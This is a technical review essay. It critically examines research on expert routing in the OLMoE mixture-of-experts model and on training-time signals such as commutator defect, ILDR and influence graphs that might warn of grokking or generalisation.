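Two examples can keep the same pathway while the experts on it change what they do. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tracked this by scoring individual neurons:

importance = √[sum over tokens of (routing weight × activation)²] × length of the neuron's output vector

They also ranked whole experts by adding up the scores within each one. Between neighbouring OLMoE checkpoints, the expert rankings had a median correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for the neuron rankings. The changes in the neuron rankings accumulated, and the correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34.

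Neuron rankings also changed when routing barely did, so pathways would not show most of this reorganisation. Zhou and colleagues picked out 240 cases in which no more than 5% of the routing load moved between experts and the correlation between neuron rankings was below 0.90. On a separate set of texts, 209 of these cases met both conditions again.

The meaning of a routing weight may also change during training. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared router scores with the strength of the experts' internal responses at 11 OLMoE checkpoints. The correlations fell after step 20,000 but stayed positive. All but the first of Li and colleagues' checkpoints come after that step, so the same routing weight may not indicate the same kind of response throughout their analysis.

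#### Differences between domains appear early

Zhou and colleagues also compared the most important neurons for different domains. At step 5,000, after 20 billion tokens, samples from the same domain already shared far more of these neurons than samples from different domains did, and this remained true for the rest of pretraining. Much of the structure specific to each domain was therefore in place by the first checkpoint that Li and colleagues examined. This suggests that sharing within domains began well before the fall in edit distance. It is compatible with individual examples converging later, because Zhou and colleagues combined many documents before ranking the neurons.

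In a fine-tuned version of OLMoE, Zhou and colleagues identified experts that held more than their share of a domain's distinctive neurons. These experts received a share of the routing 13.5 percentage points higher for their own domain than for the others. Edit distance barely separates maths from code, but this may be due more to the measure than to the model, since OLMoE evidently does route domains differently.

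### Is there a version for dense models?

Dense models use all their parameters for every token, so they have no expert choices to compare. Li and colleagues suggest constructing "virtual pathways" for such models in future work, but do not define these pathways.

The nearest comparison may be Li and Subramani's study of circuits in OLMo-2-1B, a dense model. They found a fall in consistency that resembles the first two stages in OLMoE, but no clear convergence afterwards.

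## Do shared routes show when generalisation begins?

A fall in the distance between pathways would be useful to developers if it marked when a model begins to generalise. Li and colleagues report that OLMoE memorises different groups of training examples at different times and solves related benchmark questions later, often by hundreds of thousands of steps. They call this local grokking. During the delay, the loss on the training examples stays flat but their routes keep changing, so the researchers propose using routes to monitor generalisation without a test set.

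### Measuring the delay

Li and colleagues compared the training examples from each domain with 10,000 test samples at the same ten checkpoints. The unmodified checkpoints are poor at following instructions, so the researchers gave each one three epochs of light instruction tuning with LoRA before the test. They also discarded the 10% of test samples that seemed most likely to come from the pretraining data.

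They then sorted both sides by time. A training group contains the examples that the model memorised by a given checkpoint, and a test group contains the questions that it answered reliably from a given checkpoint onwards. They matched training groups with test groups and reported the delay for four pairs, all in maths:

| Training group memorised at step | Test group solved from step | Reported delay | Range that the checkpoints allow |
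|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | 0–125,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 | 245,000–485,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 | 245,000–490,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 | 365,000–610,000 |

The longest delay lasts about 2 trillion tokens of training. Li and colleagues conclude that the model takes longer to memorise harder examples and then longer to generalise from them.

The last column of the table allows for the gaps of about 120,000 steps between checkpoints. Either event could have happened at any time since the previous checkpoint, so the first delay may be close to zero. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released 244 checkpoints of the model, one every 5,000 steps, so both events could be dated more precisely.

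#### Problems with the test questions

The test sets have fewer distinct questions than one might expect from the figure of 10,000. The code benchmark, HumanEval+, has 164 problems, and the college chemistry section of the MMLU benchmark has about 100.

A more serious problem with the maths test is that the model was trained on versions of the questions just before the test. The test uses data from *DART-Math* (2024), which generated new solutions to problems from the training sets of two benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K. The instruction tuning for maths used MetaMathQA, a dataset made from problems in the same two training sets and reworded versions of them. Removing text that the model may have been trained on in pretraining does not solve this problem.

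Every checkpoint had the same tuning, so differences between checkpoints still reflect pretraining. But these differences may partly reflect how easily a checkpoint learns from the tuning data, rather than what it could do before tuning.

### Memorising text the model has not seen

Li and colleagues count an example as memorised if its loss is low and stays within 0.05 of its final value, even if the model has not trained on that example.

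OLMoE trained on 5.133 trillion tokens, or 1.3 passes through its data, so the collection has about 3.9 trillion tokens. By step 5,000, the model had processed about 20 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the collection. If the text came in random order, nearly all the examples in the first training group were new to the model when it "memorised" them. Even by step 370,000, it had processed only about 40% of the collection.

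Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model achieves a low loss on unseen text by combining things it has already learned, and that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. It fits the usual definition, so the reported delay may be between one kind of generalisation, predicting web pages about maths, and a harder kind, solving competition problems.

*What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* defines memorisation more strictly, as exact replication of the reasoning steps in the training data, so a low loss alone would not qualify as memorisation. It checks separately whether the final answer is correct.

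Li and colleagues include an example only if its loss hardly differs from its final value, so their selection rule also guarantees the plateau in each group's loss curve.

Because the rule refers to the final loss, nobody can apply it while a model is still training. A live monitor would need a substitute, such as a loss that has been stable for the last few checkpoints, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

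### How selection can create a leap

Each test question is grouped by the first checkpoint from which the model answers it correctly, allowing at most one later error and requiring an average accuracy above 80%. A group's accuracy is therefore bound to be high from its checkpoint on, and will usually be lower before it.

Coin tosses show how strong this effect can be. Toss 1,000 coins ten times each, then pick the coins that landed tails on the sixth toss and heads on every later one. About 31 coins will qualify. Their average share of heads will be:

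- about 50% on tosses 1 to 5
- 0% on toss 6
- 100% on tosses 7 to 10.

This looks like a sudden and lasting improvement, although no coin has changed. A model's answers are not coin tosses, and questions it really learns to solve would show a leap too. But a graph of questions chosen this way cannot distinguish real learning from the effect of selection. The first version of *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports that test accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly to perfect generalisation, but selection alone can produce much the same pattern.

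Accuracy on whole benchmarks doesn't have this problem, but the results are less clear-cut. According to the first version, accuracy in some domains rose early and later declined, well before many training examples had converged. According to the final version, stable gains typically came after the model had memorised enough data, and they took longer to appear in maths and code than in the other two domains.

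### Matching groups by the similarity of their text

Li and colleagues matched test groups to training groups using a small model that measures how similar two texts are. Within each domain, they computed the average similarity for every pair of training and test groups, then chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total.

Shared routes can show that two groups of examples concern similar subjects, but not that training on one improved performance on the other. Useful training examples may look nothing like the task. For example, lists of university courses help to build induction heads. To establish that one group helped with the other, researchers would have to measure influence between the groups or retrain the model without one of them.

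The matching can also depend on very small differences. Suppose these are the average similarities between two training groups and two test groups:

| | Test group X | Test group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Training group A | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Training group B | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Suppose group A is most similar to X, but matching A with Y and B with X gives a total similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.59 for matching A with X and B with Y. The method then matches A with Y. If the model solved X at step 125,000 and Y at step 490,000, this choice would lengthen A's delay by 365,000 steps. Li and colleagues do not report the similarities or compare their matching with a random one.

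The four reported pairs use the four earliest training groups, so most of the delays would be positive even if the matching were random. As a rough comparison, suppose there was one test group at each of the nine checkpoints before the last. The average step would be about 491,000 for these test groups and is about 186,000 for the four training groups. Random matching would then give an average delay of about 305,000 steps, compared with the reported average of 335,000.

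The order of the pairs is better evidence for the matching. Later training groups were paired with later test groups in all four cases, which has a 1 in 24 probability by chance. However, this could be because easy texts resemble easy questions.

### Correlations based on a few checkpoints

The main evidence for using routes as a monitor is their correlation with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints:

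| Measure | Maths | Code | Commonsense | Organic chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between pathways | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

As accuracy rose, distances between pathways fell and consistency scores rose. Training and validation loss had weaker correlations, often in the wrong direction.

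But Li and colleagues included only the checkpoints after accuracy in each domain had begun a sustained rise. These correlations can't show whether routes changed before accuracy did, so they can't show when generalisation began. The researchers also needed the benchmark results to choose the checkpoints, although the measure is meant to make those results unnecessary.

#### How many checkpoints were there?

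The paper does not say how many checkpoints each correlation uses, but the rank correlations offer a clue. A rank correlation compares only the order of two sets of values. If n pairs of values are in perfect order except for one tie, the rank correlation is

√[1 − 6 / (n³ − n)]

Several of the published values match this formula for very small n, ignoring the minus sign for distance:

| Number of checkpoints | Rank correlation with one tie | Where the same value appears |
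|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9487 | Both route measures in maths and organic chemistry |
| 5 | 0.9747 | Both route measures in commonsense |
| 6 | 0.9856 | Consistency in code |

This is an inference, and other combinations are possible. For example, five checkpoints with two ties would also give 0.9487, and a figure caption in the first version mentions five checkpoints. The correlation for each domain therefore probably uses four to six checkpoints.

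Large correlations are common in samples this small. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed measurements, the probability of a correlation of at least 0.92 in either direction is about 8%. In organic chemistry, for example, training loss had a rank correlation of 0.9487 with accuracy, as strong as that of either route measure. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model got better at chemistry questions as it got worse at predicting its training text.

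#### Do routes predict better than the step number?

Any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will be correlated. Suppose accuracy at five successive checkpoints is 30%, 36%, 41%, 44% and 46%. The checkpoint numbers, 1 to 5, have a correlation of 0.98 with these scores, so they would be as good a monitor of this model as pathways were of OLMoE.

Li and colleagues chose checkpoints at which accuracy was rising, so the step number is the obvious baseline, but they do not report its correlation with accuracy. A stronger test would be whether accuracy improved most between the consecutive checkpoints where the distance fell most. Researchers could also compare several runs at the same step to see whether the runs with more similar routes were more accurate.

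#### Robustness checks

Li and colleagues repeated the commonsense test with LoRA matrices of rank 64 instead of 32, which gives the tuning more capacity. The correlations barely changed, at −0.99 for distance and 0.96 for consistency. This suggests the result does not depend on the rank, but steady trends would remain correlated at either rank.

They also tested their small model, nanoMoE, on four commonsense benchmarks without instruction tuning. Correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.81 to −1.00 for distance and from 0.88 to 1.00 for consistency. Tuning could not have affected these results, but the same concerns about trends and sample size apply.

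According to the paper, the researchers evaluated all ten nanoMoE checkpoints. However, every reported rank correlation is a multiple of 0.1, as it would be for five checkpoints without ties. Ten checkpoints without ties can't give the reported value of exactly 0.9. The paper doesn't report the accuracies, and such a small model may score close to chance on the hardest of these benchmarks.

### A theoretical link between routes and error

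Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why shared routes should help. It begins with a measure of similarity between two inputs, called the routing kernel:

similarity of x and x′ = sum over experts j of [weight of j for x × weight of j for x′ × K(j)]

K(j) is the dot product of the gradients of expert j's output for the two inputs, averaged over random starting parameters. Two inputs are similar if the router sends them to the same experts and those experts respond to them similarly.

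The similarities between all the training inputs form a matrix, H. Its eigenvalues, μ, measure the strength of the separate patterns in the matrix, and from them comes the effective dimension:

effective dimension = sum over eigenvalues of μ / (μ + λ)

Here λ is the strength of the regularisation. The effective dimension is roughly the number of independent patterns that the model can fit. The theorem says that, with high probability, the error on new inputs is no more than

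C₁ × bias + C₂ × (σ² × effective dimension / n + a small term)

where n is the number of training examples, σ² is the amount of noise in their labels, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The bias is λ²/n × yᵀ(H + λI)⁻²y, where y is the list of correct answers. It is large when the model can't fit those answers well.

Consider two inputs and a λ of 0.1. They either use separate experts or share one expert that responds to both in the same way:

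| Routes | Effective dimension | Bias if both answers are 1 | Bias if the answers are 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.82 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Shared | 0.95 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

Sharing a route nearly halves the effective dimension, which lowers the part of the bound that comes from noise. The bias also falls if the inputs need the same answer, but it becomes more than 100 times as large if they need opposite answers, because the model can no longer distinguish them. The theorem therefore supports shared routes only for inputs that need similar answers, and a fall in the average distance between pathways doesn't show whether these inputs are the ones converging.

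The theorem's assumptions also limit how it applies to OLMoE. It assumes a model with one layer, a fixed router, and experts that stay so close to their starting parameters that training is almost linear. OLMoE has 16 layers, and the finding is that its routes change during training. We can use the theorem to compare models with different fixed routers, but not to explain how training turns one set of routes into another. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues acknowledged that the analysis may not extend to deeper models.

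The researchers tested part of the argument on a small model with 16 experts and 200 artificial data points. They froze the router at different random settings and trained only the experts. Settings with a larger distance between pathways also had a higher effective dimension. They did not report whether those models made more errors, so the experiment supports the link between routes and effective dimension but not between routes and generalisation.

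### Should this be called grokking?

Jeffares and van der Schaar list three features that make a result more like grokking:

- **A long gap between good training performance and good test performance.** The maths pairs show gaps, although the shortest could be close to zero.
- **Near-perfect training performance.** OLMoE does not show this, because an example can count as memorised with a loss far above zero.
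- **An abrupt jump in test performance.** The paired groups show one, but the selection of test questions could have produced it.

Jeffares and van der Schaar also report that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed, and that the effect usually becomes less extreme as datasets grow. This is a reason to ask for strong evidence before concluding that grokking occurs in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

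Li and colleagues argue that grokking has to be defined differently for language models. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, while benchmarks test whether it can solve problems, so there are no matching training and test accuracies to compare. They also say that OLMoE does not show global grokking, where a model memorises most of its data at once and later improves on most test questions together, and they claim grokking only within local groups of data.

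The paper's use of "grokking" has shifted. In the first version, an example's "grokking time" is when its training loss settles, but a domain's "grokking point" is when its benchmark accuracy starts a sustained rise. These are the start and end of the delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

"Delayed benchmark gains" would describe what they observed more accurately. In the modular arithmetic experiments, the task was the same before and after the delay, and the network had demonstrably fitted its training examples. In OLMoE, the tasks before and after the delay are different, and the model had probably not yet seen many of the examples. A harder task may simply need more training.

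### A test of prediction

To show that shared routes give warning of generalisation, researchers would have to make predictions before seeing the results. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and method in advance. A test of this kind could work as follows:

1. **Choose the examples in advance.** Take a random sample of training examples from each domain without using their later loss.
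2. **Fix the measure.** Count the experts that two examples share, using the same number of experts per layer at every checkpoint.
3. **Define the start of generalisation.** For instance, use the first of three successive checkpoints at which accuracy on a whole benchmark is at least five percentage points above chance.
4. **Set the threshold.** Use OLMoE's 244 checkpoints to decide how large an increase in sharing should count as a warning.
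5. **Apply the rule to new runs without changing it.** These should include different random seeds and datasets, and some runs in which the model never learns the task.

The runs without generalisation are needed to count false alarms. If routes converge just as much in a model that never learns to solve the problems, convergence is not a useful signal of generalisation.

The rule should also be tested against simpler ones based on the step number, the validation loss or a small sample of benchmark questions. Li and colleagues emphasise that route measures need almost no computation and avoid the need for instruction tuning. But Muennighoff and colleagues tracked benchmark scores during pretraining, so direct measurement is already practical for some tasks. Routes would be worth monitoring if the warning reliably came before those scores improved, in runs not used to set the threshold.

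## Do other signals from training give better warning of generalisation?

Influence among the training examples is a more direct sign of shared structure than a pathway, which shows which experts process an example but not whether learning from it helps the model with others. If a training step on one example lowers the loss on many others, the model is learning something they have in common, but if only that example's loss falls, the model may be memorising it.

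### Agreement between training examples

Around 2019 and 2020, researchers studied how well the gradients of different examples agree, under the names stiffness and coherent gradients. Stiffness is the tendency of a step on one example to lower the loss on another. For small steps, this effect depends on the dot product of the two examples' gradients. The idea behind coherent gradients is that the shared parts of gradients add up within a batch. Suppose each of four examples has a gradient of 1 for a parameter they all use, and a gradient of 1 for a parameter that only that example uses. In the average gradient, the shared entry is 1 and each of the other entries is 0.25, so the network learns the shared structure four times as fast.

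Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators*, used gradient agreement to bound the gap between test loss and training loss. Each training step adds to the bound in proportion to the fall in training loss, multiplied by

√(1 + variance of the individual gradients / squared length of their average)

If two examples have gradients of 1 and 1, this factor is 1. If their gradients are 3 and −1, the average is still 1 but the variance is 4, so the factor rises to 2.24. Another factor, which has one value for the whole run, is smaller when gradients disagree more, and this partly offsets the increase.

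The proof assumes that the average gradient over all possible data is never more than a fixed multiple of the average gradient over the training data. Fu and colleagues expect this to hold until training gets close to convergence. The assumption is least safe for a network that is about to grok, because such a network has fitted its training examples but still makes large errors on others.

### From training examples to test data

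*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) explains why transfer between training examples might indicate transfer to test data. During the first epoch, the model has not yet trained on upcoming examples, so any change in their loss must come from training on other examples, as it would for test data. The effect of earlier training steps on upcoming examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of those steps' effect on new data.

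After the first epoch, the model has seen every example and the argument no longer strictly holds. To check how much this matters, Lyle trained several image networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded how each step changed the loss on that step's batch, on 5,000 training images and on 5,000 validation images. The average changes on the two large sets were similar, and their difference was small compared with the variation from step to step. The change on the batch was far larger than either.

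Training data can apparently replace test data in ordinary image classification, but Lyle gives reasons why this might fail elsewhere. Once a network has fitted its examples, their losses barely change. The gradients may also overfit, agreeing on the training set but not beyond it. Weight regularisation can further weaken the link between fast learning and generalisation. Grokking experiments tend to combine these conditions, with many passes over a small dataset, a training loss close to zero and strong weight decay.

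### Influence graphs

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs*, map how training examples influence one another as a network trains. In their graph, each example is a point, and the weight of the arrow from one example to another is how much optimising the first changes the loss of the second. They estimate the weights by simulating steps on batches and measuring the slope of the resulting changes in loss, a method that is practical for larger graphs.

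The arrows need a direction because influence is not quite symmetric. The dot product of two gradients is the same in either order, but curvature also matters. *D³* (2026), which presents a method for scheduling the data that language models train on, takes curvature into account and shows that this second-order effect can differ between the two directions. Suppose batches A and B both have a gradient of 1, the step size is 0.1, and the loss on B has a curvature of 4 while the loss on A has none. A step on B lowers the loss on A by 0.1, but a step on A lowers the loss on B by only 0.08.

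Tai and colleagues summarise a graph by averaging the incoming influence on each example, then averaging over the examples. They prove that this number bounds generalisation under certain assumptions, and they report that it correlates strongly with test accuracy when some training labels are wrong. This correlation makes sense because wrong labels pull the network in conflicting directions. But it may not hold in a grokking run, where all the labels are correct and generalisation is only delayed.

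The graphs also pass through distinct phases during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues predict that influence peaks at such transitions. Neither the phases nor the prediction shows that influence changes before test accuracy does.

### When the order of training steps matters

Curvature also means that the order of two steps can matter. A step on batch A followed by one on batch B usually leads to slightly different parameters from the reverse order. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses this difference as a warning signal, the commutator defect:

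defect = distance between the two end points / (length of step on A × length of step on B)

Suppose a network has one parameter, currently 1, and the step size is 0.1. Batches A and B both have a gradient of 1 there, but only the loss on A has curvature. Stepping on A and then B takes the parameter to 0.8. In the reverse order, the step on B takes it to 0.9 first. If A's curvature is 1, its gradient at 0.9 is 0.9, so the parameter ends at 0.81. The end points are 0.01 apart, and dividing by the step size squared gives a defect of 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 1. If A's curvature is 10, its gradient at 0.9 is zero, so the parameter stays at 0.9. The end points are then 0.1 apart, and the defect is 10.

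The calculation uses only training data. Every 100 to 500 steps, Xu runs it on five pairs of batches and takes the median result. Xu gives a warning when this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training.

Xu had already studied modular arithmetic and then added two tasks. In SCAN, a network with about 1.5 million parameters translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other task, a network with about 150,000 parameters trains on only 50 strings of brackets and gives the nesting depth at each position in a string.

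#### How much warning does it give?

Xu dated generalisation to when test accuracy reached 98% at three evaluations in a row. The alarm went off before generalisation in all 15 bracket runs that generalised and in 11 of the 12 that did on SCAN. In the remaining SCAN run, it never went off. The lead ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

The long leads mostly reflect how early the alarm goes off, and the alarm is little help in predicting how long the wait will be. On SCAN, the alarm always went off between steps 700 and 3,000, while generalisation began anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. In two runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one run generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. On the bracket task at one learning rate, the run with the earliest alarm generalised last, and the run with the latest alarm generalised first.

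Xu fits a power law to the lead times, which for SCAN is

lead = 0.149 × (step of generalisation)^1.18

The formula can't predict when generalisation will begin, because that step is one of its inputs. It also can't hold for slow runs, because if generalisation begins after about step 39,000, the formula gives a lead longer than the run up to that point.

The definition of generalisation matters too. In a separate analysis of six of these runs, Xu used the first step with 95% accuracy instead. The alarms came at the same steps, but the leads were much shorter:

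| Task | Mean lead over lasting 98% accuracy | Mean lead over first reaching 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 4,733 steps | 800 steps |
| SCAN | 5,767 steps | 2,033 steps |

#### False alarms and interventions

Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, on the grounds that none of them generalised. But some of these runs may still have triggered the alarm, and Xu does not report how many did. In the modular arithmetic controls, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold, well beyond the tenfold threshold.

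A related measure separated the runs better. Shortly before the network generalised on the bracket task, the gap between the two end points aligned two to three times as strongly with the directions in which the network had been learning as with random directions. In the controls, this ratio stayed near 1. Xu tested the measure at one learning rate.

The share of the parameters' movement that lies along a single direction also failed as a warning signal. It began to fall before generalisation on the bracket task but kept rising through generalisation on SCAN.

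Xu also tried to change the timing. The results for increasing the defect were mixed:

- **Brackets.** One push in the direction of the commutator brought generalisation forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500.
- **SCAN.** A push of this kind prevented generalisation. Repeated noise led to generalisation at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in unaltered runs. But unaltered runs at the same learning rate in the main experiment had generalised by step 7,200.
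- **Modular arithmetic.** Increasing the defect had no effect.

Suppressing the part of each gradient outside the directions already learned delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks. On the bracket task, one version of the suppression delayed generalisation to about step 4,500, which is within the range of ordinary runs with other seeds. Suppression also removes part of the training signal, which could slow learning whether or not the order of steps matters.

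### How tightly a network groups its answers

The next signal comes from the network's representations of inputs it did not train on. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, takes the vector that enters the output layer for each held-out input and groups the vectors by correct answer. ILDR stands for the inter- to intra-class distance ratio:

ILDR = average squared distance between group centres / average squared distance of inputs from their own group's centre

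Suppose each vector has one entry. The inputs with answer A are at 1 and 7, and those with answer B are at 3 and 9. The centres are at 4 and 6, so the ratio is 4/9, or 0.44. If the A inputs move to 3 and 5 and the B inputs to 7 and 9, the centres are at 4 and 8, and the ratio rises to 16/1, or 16. An output layer can now separate the groups easily.

Golwala raises a flag when ILDR reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and dates generalisation by the first evaluation with more than 95% accuracy. These are the results for arithmetic modulo 97 and for combining permutations of five objects:

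| Task | Flag at step | Generalisation at step | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4,000 | 4,400 | 400 |
| Multiplication (mean of 8 seeds) | 4,150 | 5,100 | 950 |
| Division | 6,200 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Permutations | 5,400 | 20,200 | 14,800 |

The flag came first for all eight multiplication seeds, by 500 to 1,300 steps. The total size of the weights, an older indicator, changed on average 450 steps after generalisation.

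The flag gave no advance warning when the network trained on more data. With 40% of the possible pairs, the network generalised at step 3,000 and the flag came 500 steps later. With 50%, both came at step 3,100. Golwala suggests that when data is plentiful, the representations reorganise at the same time as accuracy rises. A simpler explanation is that the rule needs a baseline from step 3,000, so it could hardly have given advance warning in either run.

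#### Comparison with accuracy itself

ILDR requires held-out inputs with known answers, which can also be used to measure test accuracy and test loss. Golwala does not compare ILDR with an early rise in either. In five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the flag was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, compared with about 1% for guessing among 97 answers. A rule such as "accuracy has passed 5%" might have given a similar warning with less computation. Because accuracy varied so much between runs, the flag also does not show how close a network is to full generalisation.

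Golwala then changed the training settings when the flag appeared. Raising the learning rate or the weight decay brought generalisation forward from an average of step 5,567 to about step 5,000. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed it to step 16,267. When the learning rate was cut to a tenth, two of three runs did not generalise within 20,000 steps. According to the paper, the settings went back to normal after 500 steps, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of more than 10,000 steps.

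These experiments show that learning rate and weight decay affect the timing of generalisation. To show that the flag marks a special moment, Golwala would have had to make the same changes at other times. The false alarm rate is also unknown, because every run with unaltered settings eventually generalised.

### A network that never generalises

In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) provide the kind of control that these studies lack. They used addition modulo 97 with half of the 9,409 pairs for training, a standard setting in which networks grok, and then changed only how they divided the pairs.

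Since a + b = b + a, each sum of two different numbers appears twice in the table. A random split often puts 12 + 30 in the training set and 30 + 12 in the test set. Tian and colleagues kept both versions of each sum in the same set. The training set had 4,705 examples, and the model, optimiser and settings were the same as before. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, the network fitted its training examples, but validation accuracy stayed low and validation loss did not fall.

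The mirror pairs affect how many distinct sums the training set covers. If half of the table is for training, the approximate coverage is:

| Share of mirror pairs kept together | Distinct sums covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (typical of a random split) | 75% | Late generalisation |
| 70% | 65% | Late generalisation begins to return |
| 100% | 50% | No generalisation |

This fits the results of Eichin and colleagues, who counted each mirror pair once. Their addition network generalised after training on 63% of the sums. Keeping mirror pairs together does not prevent generalisation if the training set covers enough distinct sums. A longer run might also have ended differently, since small reductions in data can greatly lengthen the delay before generalisation.

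#### Which indicators still moved?

Tian and colleagues checked three indicators that earlier research had linked to grokking:

- **Slingshots.** These are sudden spikes in the training loss. They still appeared, so they would have given a false alarm.
- **Key frequencies.** Some frequencies stood out in the network that never generalised, as they do in networks that have learned modular addition, but much less clearly. Someone using them as a progress measure would have seen slight progress where validation accuracy showed none.
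- **Training set size.** Some researchers argue that grokking requires a minimum number of examples. The number was the same here as in the runs that grokked, so a raw count is not enough.

The frequencies might still be useful with a stricter threshold, because their concentration differed between the two cases. But a threshold chosen only from successful runs could easily be too low.

#### Overlapping regions

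Tian and colleagues explain the result by comparing two sets of parameter settings, those with low training loss and those with low validation loss. If the sets overlap only partly, training can reach a setting that fits only the training examples. Grokking occurs when training enters the overlap late. If the two sets almost coincide, any network that fits the training data also generalises, so there is no long delay.

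Their evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody can map these sets in a large network. They trained networks on growing subsets of a table of powers, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. As the subsets grew, fewer combinations led to memorisation alone, and more led to training and validation accuracy rising together. None of the combinations produced grokking, so the experiment does not show how a delay in generalisation arises.

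### How accuracy can jump while the error hardly changes

When a network generalises, its accuracy may jump without any sudden change inside the network. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) analyses this using margins. In a problem with two possible answers, the margin for a test input is positive if the model's answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of test inputs with a positive margin, so it changes only when a margin crosses zero.

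In one of Amir's models, margins rise smoothly towards a final value. Suppose the margin for a test input at step t is

margin = 1 − d × e^(−0.001t)

where d measures how far the input starts from its final margin of 1. This margin crosses zero at step 1,000 × ln(d). For three inputs with d equal to 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1:

| Step | Margins | Accuracy | Mean squared distance from final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
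| 0 | −0.90, −1.00, −1.10 | 0% | 4.01 |
| 600 | −0.04, −0.10, −0.15 | 0% | 1.21 |
| 700 | 0.06, 0.01, −0.04 | 67% | 0.99 |
| 800 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 | 100% | 0.81 |

Accuracy goes from 0% to 100% between steps 600 and 800, but most of the error had already gone by step 600.

Amir proves that this contrast can be arbitrarily extreme. The proof uses a model that learns one pattern quickly and another slowly. The fast pattern brings the training loss below a chosen level, and the slow one determines when the test answers become correct. As the slow pattern gets slower, the delay before generalisation grows without limit, while the time accuracy takes to rise from zero to one shrinks towards zero. The change in average test error during this jump also shrinks towards zero. With a fast rate of 1, reducing the slow rate from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the delay from about 7 to 14 units of time and shortens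 the jump from 0.16 units to 0.01.

The features in Amir's model never change during training, yet its accuracy still rises late and abruptly, so such a rise does not prove that a network has reorganised itself. Amir presents this as a proof that such cases exist and does not claim that ordinary networks behave this way. In Nanda and colleagues' network, for instance, a new mechanism did form.

### One training run with several starting dates

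When generalisation begins also depends on the test inputs. In the example above, the model's answers would switch from wrong to right at about step 640 if the test inputs all had d = 1.9, but at about step 3,000 of the same training run if they all had d = 20.

Amir gives an extreme case with a simple linear model. The model answers one test input correctly from the first moment of training and never answers another correctly, although the training run is identical. So no measurement of training alone, even a perfect one, can show when generalisation begins for every possible test set. A measure such as the commutator defect can work only if the test data are suitably related to the training data.

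Random splits of an arithmetic table provide such a relation, but they also mix two kinds of test question. When half the table is used for training, about half of the test sums appear in the training set with their numbers in reverse order. A network could answer these by learning that order does not matter, without being able to add. Reporting accuracy on them separately from the other test sums might show that generalisation starts at different points in training for the two groups.

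### Comparing the signals

| Signal | What it needs | Timing | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between training batches | Training data, and losses before and after a step | Follows the change in test loss at the same step | CIFAR-10 image networks |
| Commutator defect | Training data, and about 20 extra gradient calculations per measurement | Came first in 26 of the 27 SCAN and bracket runs that generalised | About 1.5 million parameters |
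| ILDR | Held-out data with correct answers | Usually came first, but not with more training data | Two layers of width 256 |
| Key frequencies | Knowledge of the finished mechanism | Can move without generalisation | Two layers of width 128 |

Of these signals, the commutator defect has the best record of preceding generalisation without using test data. Its main weaknesses are that its number of false alarms is unknown and that it often gives its warning near the start of training. Expert routes are the only signal tested on a model with several billion parameters, but the results do not establish that routes change before accuracy does.

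Applying these signals to existing language models would require closely spaced checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, and ILDR's average lead on multiplication was 950 steps, so a lead of that length could fall entirely between two checkpoints. Measuring during training avoids this problem but slows training down. In Golwala's tests, one ILDR evaluation took the same time as 25 to 41 training steps. An exact influence graph would also need a separate gradient for every example.

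A check for false alarms would be much easier. All of Xu's experiments on SCAN and brackets take about 24 hours on one Apple computer, and the addition network of Tian and colleagues is similar in size. Researchers could calculate the commutator defect and ILDR on both the random split and the split that keeps mirror pairs together, using the published thresholds. If the measures crossed those thresholds as early and as often on one split as on the other, they would be detecting something about training in general rather than signs that generalisation is approaching.
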